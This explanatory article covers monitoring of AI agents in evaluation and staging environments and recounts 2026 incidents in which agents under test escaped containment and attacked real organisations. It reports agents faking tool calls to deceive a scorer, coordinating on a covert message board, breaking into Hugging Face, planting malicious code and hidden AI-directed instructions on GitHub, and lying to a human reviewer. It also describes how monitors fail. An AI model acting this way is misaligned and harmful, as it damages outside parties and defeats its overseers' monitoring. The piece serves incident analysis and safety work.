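# Monitoring AI agents in evaluation and staging environments that lack production guardrails

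## What evaluation and staging environments are, and which guardrails they lack

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that carries out typed commands) or a web browser. Developers use an evaluation environment, made up of computers, a network and services, to measure what an agent can do. Engineers use a staging environment, a copy of the production system, to test software before release. Both environments often lack production guardrails, the protections in the released product: classifiers that detect misuse, standing instructions to the model, permission checks and review of actions.

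The gap became public in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in their own tests had acted against real organisations. In each case the agents ran without some of the guardrails that customers' agents have. The set-up of the tests, from the software around the model to the logs that each machine kept, affected how much the missing guardrails contributed and how soon staff could notice the problem.

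### One run of one agent

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a bug in a program that misreads dates. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops among the harness's parts. The harness first sends the model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, and then the task. The model replies with a command that lists the program's files. The harness checks the command against its permissions, runs it and returns the output, and the model replies with the next command. This loop continues until the model reports that the bug is fixed or the harness reaches a limit on time or length.

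The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that is supposed to limit what the agent can reach. To check its repair, the agent needs a software library that the sandbox lacks. The sandbox has no internet access, but the agent can contact a package server, an internal machine that keeps copies of public software and fetches missing packages from outside. The agent requests the library, and the server downloads it. The agent's request has caused egress, which is network traffic that leaves an environment, even though the sandbox itself never contacted the internet.

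The research environment described in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026) worked much this way. Agents could use a shell, Python and a browser and install packages inside containers, with internal package servers replacing the public registries. This design leaves fewer routes out of the sandbox and makes the package server the one most worth attacking, and the agents that reached Hugging Face got out through it.

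A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first prompt until the agent stops. Evaluators usually repeat a task over many runs because the same model can act differently each time. The transcript of a run records the prompts, the tool calls and their results. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, if the harness keeps it. A transcript of the bug fix would contain the agent's request for the library. The package server's own logs, if it kept any, would contain what the server then did on the network.

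The same model can score differently in different harnesses. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 146 biology problems in three harnesses. The model solved 38% of them in a basic harness, 48% in Anthropic's coding product Claude Code and 62% in a harness from LatchBio, the company where the researchers work. LatchBio had an interest in the last figure, but the spread is wide enough that a score describes the model and harness together.

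### Five settings compared

Agents work in several settings over a model's life. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. Developers try out a product in staging, their own employees use the model internally, and customers use it in production.

| Setting | Who uses it | Guardrails usually present | What the agent can reach |
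|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Researchers who train the model | Sandbox and network limits; often no misuse classifiers | The task's files and tools, shared package servers, sometimes a filtered web service |
| Capability evaluation | The developer's test teams and outside evaluators | Sandbox; usually the model's safety training; misuse classifiers off in cyber tests | Simulated targets and package servers; in some tests the open internet |
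| Staging | Engineers who prepare a release | A partial copy of the product's guardrails, different at each company | Copies of company services, and real ones wherever a copied setting still points to them |
| Internal use | The developer's employees | Sandboxes or classifiers on the most autonomous uses; later review of transcripts | Source code and internal services |
| Production | Customers | Misuse classifiers, system prompt, permission checks, review of risky actions | Whatever the customer connects: files, accounts, the web |

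Production has the most guardrails. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a system prompt that encourages the model to stay within bounds, and an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions and blocks it or asks the user if it is risky. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), classifiers check the inputs and outputs of the company's released models in real time and block prohibited activity such as malware development. For its internal agents, Anthropic used sandboxes or classifiers on the most autonomous uses and automatically reviewed infrastructure code before it took effect. Evaluations had fewer guardrails. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both companies have since added monitoring to training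 and evaluation.

An environment with few guardrails can still give agents broad access. AISI ran its agents with the developers' cyber classifiers off and the open internet available, a combination that the public product does not offer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI allowed internet access because it wanted conditions close to those of a capable human attacker and because the agents needed to download tools.

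### Why evaluators switch guardrails off

Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 break-in exercises without a filter. If a classifier then stops 95% of runs, regardless of difficulty, about three successes remain. An evaluator who sees a score of 3% can't tell whether the model is strong but filtered or weak and unfiltered. Refusals cause the same problem, because a model that declines an exercise hasn't shown whether it could complete it. Besides removing the classifier, evaluators therefore sometimes use a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual safety training.

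For this reason, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the evaluation from which its agents escaped, without the production classifiers. ExploitGym measures whether a model can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI wanted to estimate the model's maximum ability. AISI called such choices common practice in testing frontier models, the most advanced models of their time.

The scores matter because developers use them to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Under the safety frameworks described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its members set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards if it has. A test that understates the model's ability leads to a release with too little protection. The developer also cannot assume that the classifier will always be in effect, because users look for ways around it and some customers legitimately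 work without it. For example, Anthropic gives certain partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

These are good reasons to measure the model without guardrails, but Anthropic concedes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that testing without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The reasons also apply only to guardrails that would change the score, such as a filter that stops an exploit halfway. They don't justify going without a log of the agent's network connections, which can be kept without the agent noticing.

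Instructions about scope are a less clear case. A prompt that names the permitted targets rules out routes a real attacker might take, so it may slightly lower the agent's measured ability. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to include such limits in every prompt anyway, and to phrase them as orders about what the agent should not do rather than claims about what it cannot do. This tradeoff seems sensible because the excluded routes run through other people's systems.

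### Guardrails removed and guardrails never installed

A test can lack a guardrail because someone removed it or because no one added it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each chose to run without cyber classifiers. It is less clear whether OpenAI removed the system prompt and auto-review. Both belong to the Codex product, and OpenAI evaluates research models with lighter, generic prompts, so the test harness may never have had them. AISI never built live monitoring for its evaluation, so its security team caught the suspicious traffic with general tools.

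Staging environments often omit guardrails. For example, a company might copy its customer-service agent into staging to try a new version. In production, a separate service checks every message with a misuse classifier. The engineers replace that service with a stub that returns "allowed" for every message, because the real one costs money and the testers are colleagues. They also disconnect the alerts so that tests don't wake the on-call staff. If the copied configuration still contains a live password for the customer database, the agent has the same access to customer data as in production, with almost none of the checks. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported happened in training and evaluation, so the danger in staging is still inferred from how such copies work rather than from a documented case.

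A team that deliberately switches off a classifier may have weighed the risk and may know how to switch it back on. It is worse if a guardrail was left out by oversight, because there is no decision for anyone to revisit. It is worse still if everyone wrongly believes the guardrail is in place. In one case, Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's environment had left the connection open.

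### Steering, blocking and recording

A guardrail can steer what the model attempts, block an action it has already chosen, or record what happened so that a person or program can examine it. In the bug-fixing example, an instruction to install only approved packages steers the model. A rule on the package server blocks requests for any other package, and the server's log records which requests it accepted and rejected.

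One piece of software often does several of these jobs. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A misuse classifier in production can likewise stop a request and, in the same step, log a score that is used for alerts.

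An evaluator who switches off such a classifier to stop it from blocking also loses its scores, log entries and alerts. The transcript may survive, but nothing flags the worrying run among thousands of ordinary ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the models in its July incidents had neither the usual classifiers nor the usual monitoring, and it found the intrusions only when it went back through 141,006 runs.

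In detection-only mode, the classifier scores and logs activity but does not block it. The capability score stays valid as long as nothing from the classifier gets back to the agent. In cyber tests, though, an ordinary misuse classifier that flags exploits will raise alerts even on runs that stay entirely within the exercise. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe, although writing exploits was the assigned task. A monitor (any program, model or person that examines an agent's activity and raises alerts) needs a definition of what the exercise covers, so Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each test.

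In reinforcement learning, if a classifier ends a run and the run earns no reward, training can strengthen whatever behaviour the classifier fails to detect. To avoid rewarding evasion, Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how often the model does it. In the earlier example, an evaluator would measure capability by ordering the agent to break into the package server and counting the successes. The evaluator would measure propensity by assigning the date bug, withholding the library and counting the runs in which the agent breaks into the server unasked. Compromise propensity is the share of runs, under stated conditions, in which an agent breaks into systems outside its task. This share depends on the conditions. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the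 production harness and system prompt reduced it sharply.

A model's ExploitGym score and its tendency to leave the exercise don't predict each other well. A model with an excellent score might never leave, and an intrusion may take little skill. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this severe, and Anthropic has since added tests for it. One test uses a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of data, but misconfigures it so that no solution exists inside the permitted scope. The test measures what the agent does once it is stuck. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable surprise in internal use, where a long-running model failed in ways existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI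 paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use.

### Containment and monitoring

Containment limits what an agent can reach, while monitoring shows what it does, whether or not it stays within those limits. A sound sandbox protects other systems even without monitoring, but if it fails, the people running the agent may first learn of it from whoever was harmed.

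No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox into AISI's own systems. The agents instead attacked outsiders, whom they could reach through the sandbox's open internet connection. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with that connection and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. AISI had not expected this; it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI's environment, by contrast, was supposed to be closed to direct internet traffic, but its agents found flaws in the package server that OpenAI did not know about.

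The agents in Anthropic's incidents did not need such a flaw. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Someone who reads only the prompt cannot tell whether the network is sealed or open. A connection test before the run or a record of the traffic during it would have shown which it was.

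## What monitors showed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people at OpenAI had noticed agents misusing the research environment on three occasions. Work continued after the first two. After the third, staff repaired the damage and restarted the tests two days later, but the people leading the repair did not know what their colleagues had seen earlier. The fullest record of these weeks is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which gives times in UTC.

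### Notes in the package server

The package server in OpenAI's research environment was Artifactory, made by JFrog. Agents in separate sandboxes logged in to it with a shared credential, so one agent could read a file that another had left there.

The table of events at the end of OpenAI's report dates the first known file of this kind to 20 April. The main text begins later, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from Google Drive links that it couldn't open. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file behind. The report doesn't explain the gap between the two dates or mention anyone noticing either file at the time.

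On 12 May an agent in another training run lacked a protein database file and wrote a note to Artifactory asking any agent that found the file to upload it. By the next day other agents had found such notes and were adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared credential let the agents write to the server without breaking in.

On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet, partly using information from the board. Other agents reached the internet the same day through a filtered web service that OpenAI provides for some workloads. They found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had exposed publicly, created a repository with them and set up a relay on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July intrusion more than six weeks later, but both involved Hugging Face and the same kind of leaked credential.

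Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI does not say which team this was, whether it was reading transcripts or network logs, or whom it told. The activity continued, and by 17 June agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second Artifactory server.

The internet access should have been easier to act on than the note in the package server. OpenAI had forbidden the connection, so an agent that was on the internet had already defeated a control. A stray note can be dismissed as an oddity, and nobody could have known how far the habit of leaving them would spread.

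### The port sweep of 27 June

A month later, the agents working in Artifactory included some in the ExploitGym cyber evaluation. On the evening of 26 June, they exploited a flaw in how the server renewed login tokens and gained administrator rights. Within half an hour, they had created two administrator accounts.

The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in the research environment. A port sweep contacts many machines to find which services respond, and intruders use it to map a network they have just entered. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory "as an improvised message board and a network pivot", according to OpenAI's report. A pivot is a stepping stone from one part of a network to another. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

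The responders may not have described the activity in those terms on the day. OpenAI wrote the sentence two months later and may have mixed what the responders found with what the investigation established afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and WIRED both take the sentence to mean that the responders traced the sweep to agents using the board.

The report doesn't explain the advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so a port sweep can look like part of the exercise. The sweep was outside the exercise, because each agent had its own target program and instructions to use one specified vulnerability.

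On 29 June, two days after the alert, agents first ran plugins that let them execute commands on the package server at any time. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have been too late to keep them from getting administrator rights, but it might have prevented this lasting access.

### Outage, clean-up and restart

The agents' traffic grew until Artifactory went down late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and WIRED notes that the report doesn't explain the delay. This time the responders found much more: an unauthorised administrator-level user, unauthorised repositories and the plugins. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

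A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Others at OpenAI already knew about the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, says that the board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" of this response. Rebuilding the server erased the messages as a side effect. Axios' earlier *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives a different impression, reporting that the company cleared the message board, patched the flaw and believed it had fixed the problem.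 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that month in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

Responders would probably have chosen a different repair if they had known about the board. A responder who knew only about the rogue account and the faulty token route could reasonably treat the incident as one intrusion through one flaw, and patch the flaw. Knowing about the board would also have raised the questions of how many agents had learned the technique from it and what the models had picked up while it existed. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July attack during the weeks when the board and the internet access were open. When it later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with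 other agents, had risen sharply as training went on, which a new server could not undo.

A small sign of trouble also appeared before the restart, at 12:56 on 6 July, when the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses through it. OpenAI lists the attempts in its table of events without saying whether anyone looked at them at the time.

### The intrusion

After the attack, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), dates the first of the new runs they examined to about 21:00 on 7 July. By just after midnight, agents had reached a public bug tracker on the internet.

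By late afternoon on 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. At about 23:00, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted the request for help that started the main board. It put the request in a folder name this time, instead of a file name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 9 July, an agent that had just taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. The blocked attempt was a warning sign, but OpenAI's report mentions no alert from it.

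On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose its secrets, and by 16:07 they were running commands on Hugging Face servers. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

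OpenAI's security staff saw none of this as it happened. The attack weakened at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as its main coordinators. The researchers suspect some outside process killed the runs but don't know which, and neither report links the event to a security decision. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

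### Two investigations meet

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI detected the agents through their activity inside its own systems. At 12:03 on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual calls from Artifactory's roles to OpenAI's identity systems, which control what each account and service may do. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents broke out of a container onto the machine running it and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so OpenAI might have lost its means of watching the agents if it had responded more slowly.

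Nobody had yet connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders went through files that the agents had stored in an outside account, found Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the host name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Making the connection depended on records from both companies. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

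Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the evaluation. OpenAI reported that all workloads of that model family had stopped by 23 July, and it ended training and use of the model on 25 July. It then found one more version from the family, which it shut down on 29 July.

### How long the warnings went unanswered

OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July, about 54 days after the internal sighting and 22 days after the port-sweep alert. It had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July.

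| Signal or decision | Date (2026) | Who noticed at the time | Days until the attack (11 July) | Days until the full block (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known file from an agent | 20 April | Nobody on record | 82 | 91 |
| First message to other agents | 12 May | Nobody on record | 60 | 69 |
| Message board and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | An internal team | 46 | 55 |
| Port sweep | 27 June | On-call responders | 14 | 23 |
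| Alert after the outage | 5 July | Responders and their leaders | 6 | 15 |
| Restart of cyber evaluations | 7 July | OpenAI's own decision | 4 | 13 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | 16 July | OpenAI, as a customer | After the attack | 4 |
| Alert on identity systems | 19 July | Responders | After the attack | 1 |

The 55-day and 23-day figures measure slightly different things. The 55 days run from a sighting around training runs in May, whose date is approximate, to the end of an evaluation in July. The 23 days start and end with ExploitGym, with a pause for the repair in between, so they better measure how long a known problem lasted. The 14 days between the port sweep and the attack matter more for prevention, because nothing OpenAI did after 11 July could have stopped the initial break-in at Hugging Face.

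### What METR and Redwood found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

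ExploitGym is a capture-the-flag test, and within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of the work on the board then went into deceiving this scorer. The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues to how the scorer worked.

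OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by handing in the generated flag. OpenAI's summary confirms this, and also that most of the agents already had the right flag. Its technical report places more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The two explanations overlap, since the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might have contained both answers and clues about scoring. The agents' messages and reasoning fit the scorer explanation better, because agents that already had the flag would gain little from stealing another copy.

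Some agents also tampered with their own records to deceive a scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, where the record shows one command but the agent ran another. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, never human readers. The researchers add that more careful fakes would have been harder to detect.

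OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements may be true if those logs differ from the transcripts given to the outside researchers, but neither report establishes whether they do. The answer matters for any later investigation that relies on transcripts alone.

### What the investigators could and could not see

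OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the clean-up. Their scope excluded the message boards of May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July, and the company's detection and response, so their findings do not cover who at OpenAI knew what. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

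Within that period they had good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, plus a copy of the main board. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and captured a little over 90% of the activity itself. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

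OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the rest are paraphrased. It also removed some figures, as well as details of how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers say that, apart from what they flag in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting.

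A more serious weakness is that there was too much text for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. For example, one summary did not make clear that an attacking agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The researchers say they could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. The number of messages is probably sound because it comes fairly directly from the server, but the share of agents in the attack and their motives depend much more on Sol's sorting and are better read as estimates.

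### Why the warnings did not reach security leaders

OpenAI's report records what its staff decided but gives almost none of their reasoning. It does not explain why the team that saw forbidden internet access in May did not pursue it, or why on-call staff in June thought the run could continue. WIRED found that some employees knew of the message board but apparently did not report it to the appropriate safety and security leaders. WIRED could not establish why. Jake Williams, a vice president at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked WIRED why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests long before the attack if it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory.

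Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the prompt OpenAI gave the agents was also omitted. The outside researchers partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions limited each agent to one intended vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. No second source does this for the employees' side.

OpenAI says the signals look clearer now than they did then. Its report says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". A spokesperson repeated this when WIRED asked why the knowledge had not reached more senior staff, and added that OpenAI was still working on coordination and response. Stuckey made a similar point about the July clean-up, writing that the investigators' theory that day was "wildly different from what we know now".

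Some of the warning signs are clear only in hindsight. In May nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack through a package server, and a few notes asking for missing files would not have suggested one. OpenAI has less excuse over the forbidden internet access, which broke a rule it had set in advance, and even less over the restart. By 6 July the responders knew that agents under test had gained administrator control of a shared server. That was reason enough to ask for closer monitoring of the next runs, even without knowing about the message board. Yet the agents were back on the internet within hours, and OpenAI learned of it twelve days later. OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

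The employees' reasons may still become public through legal action. Attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the incident, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

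## Other cases in which agents under test reached real systems

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. AISI had given these agents internet access, so they did not have to find a way out. At Anthropic and Meta, agents under test got internet access by mistake.

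### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with one already in use. A cyber range is a simulated corporate network where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total, and later found that the models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The remaining five models stayed within the exercise in all 44 of their runs.

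These rates are rough. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and about 1% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the intervals overlap slightly. But the runs were not fully independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left for them. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that AISI does not present the figures as a comparison and has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The rates also cover more than break-ins, since some of the 19 actions were preparations or messages.

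Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent in a 34-hour run. The agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a developer's public code repository whose name matched a word from the range's fictional theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent nevertheless concluded that a machine inside the range would install updates to one developer's software, and it set out to insert malicious code into that software.

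The agent submitted the code on GitHub along with a working bug fix. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the code and used a second fake account to vouch for its own work. It also sent the developers messages and files under invented names and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the discussion. The project's maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

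According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent in another run published the login for its own GitHub account so that other agents on the same exercise could find it. In a separate run, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six outside network services and exposed an attack server to the internet, although the attack failed.

AISI's first alert came from general security monitoring, which flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

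The response was fast once the alert arrived, but about three days had already passed since the first unsanctioned action. A stranger recognised the attack before AISI stopped it, as the agent was still running when it answered the warning on GitHub. A general tool can pick out Tor traffic because it is unusual, but visits to GitHub are much less unusual, especially in a test where agents are supposed to download tools.

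In August, AISI named several causes. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Some agents, however, went beyond that scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. Until then, it had not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such instructions. AISI has since stopped giving agents open internet access by default, and it has scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews.

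### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

AISI's early evidence on this question was mixed. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, the main agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which described the behaviour as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as its operators intended. This conclusion is based on experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who replayed the run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code.

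When a transcript grows too long, the harness routinely replaces the earlier part with a summary, which the model then works from. In the replays, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. In separate trials, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

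With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The direct order worked far better than evidence about who the target was.

Kumari writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued "despite recognising that its actions could harm a real person". This claim is stronger than the experiments support. The clearest admissions came after the researchers added evidence that the original agent did not have and asked questions that nobody had asked during the original run. Among replays where a model attacked, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

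The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. If the model had just been confused, some of its mistakes should have supported the idea that the maintainer was real.

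Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) often attacked in replays where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

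Anthropic's replays showed a larger difference between models. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The point at which the replays began may explain part of the difference from AISI's results. AISI's replays began when the attack was well under way, so they measured whether a model would abandon a plan, while Anthropic's measured how often a model started the attack.

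All these experiments are limited because the maintainer in a replay is simulated. A model that says so is right, and it might behave differently towards a real person. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. But in July Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. For this reason Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat an attack in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

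They also suggest a deeper cause, which is that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not test this, because it would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### Environments that evaluators wrongly believed to be isolated

Anthropic's four known incidents all happened in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner, which the trade publication Forkast identifies as the firm Irregular. In each one, the prompt wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

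Anthropic found the first three incidents in a review of past runs completed in July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April, so the incidents went unnoticed for up to about three months. The review used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

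Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with a similar name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network. Across four runs, the model attacked the company, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its mistake was mainly about permission.

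An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence indicated that it was real, but the model concluded that it was inside a full replica and broke into third parties' accounts. It later identified its error and stopped at once. Anthropic warns that the model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most replays.

Mythos 5 had the clearest warning that it was on the real internet and did the least in response. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, so that its fictional target would install it. Early on, it noted that the site's bot protection suggested the real internet. In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and continued.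 More than a thousand actions later, it published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

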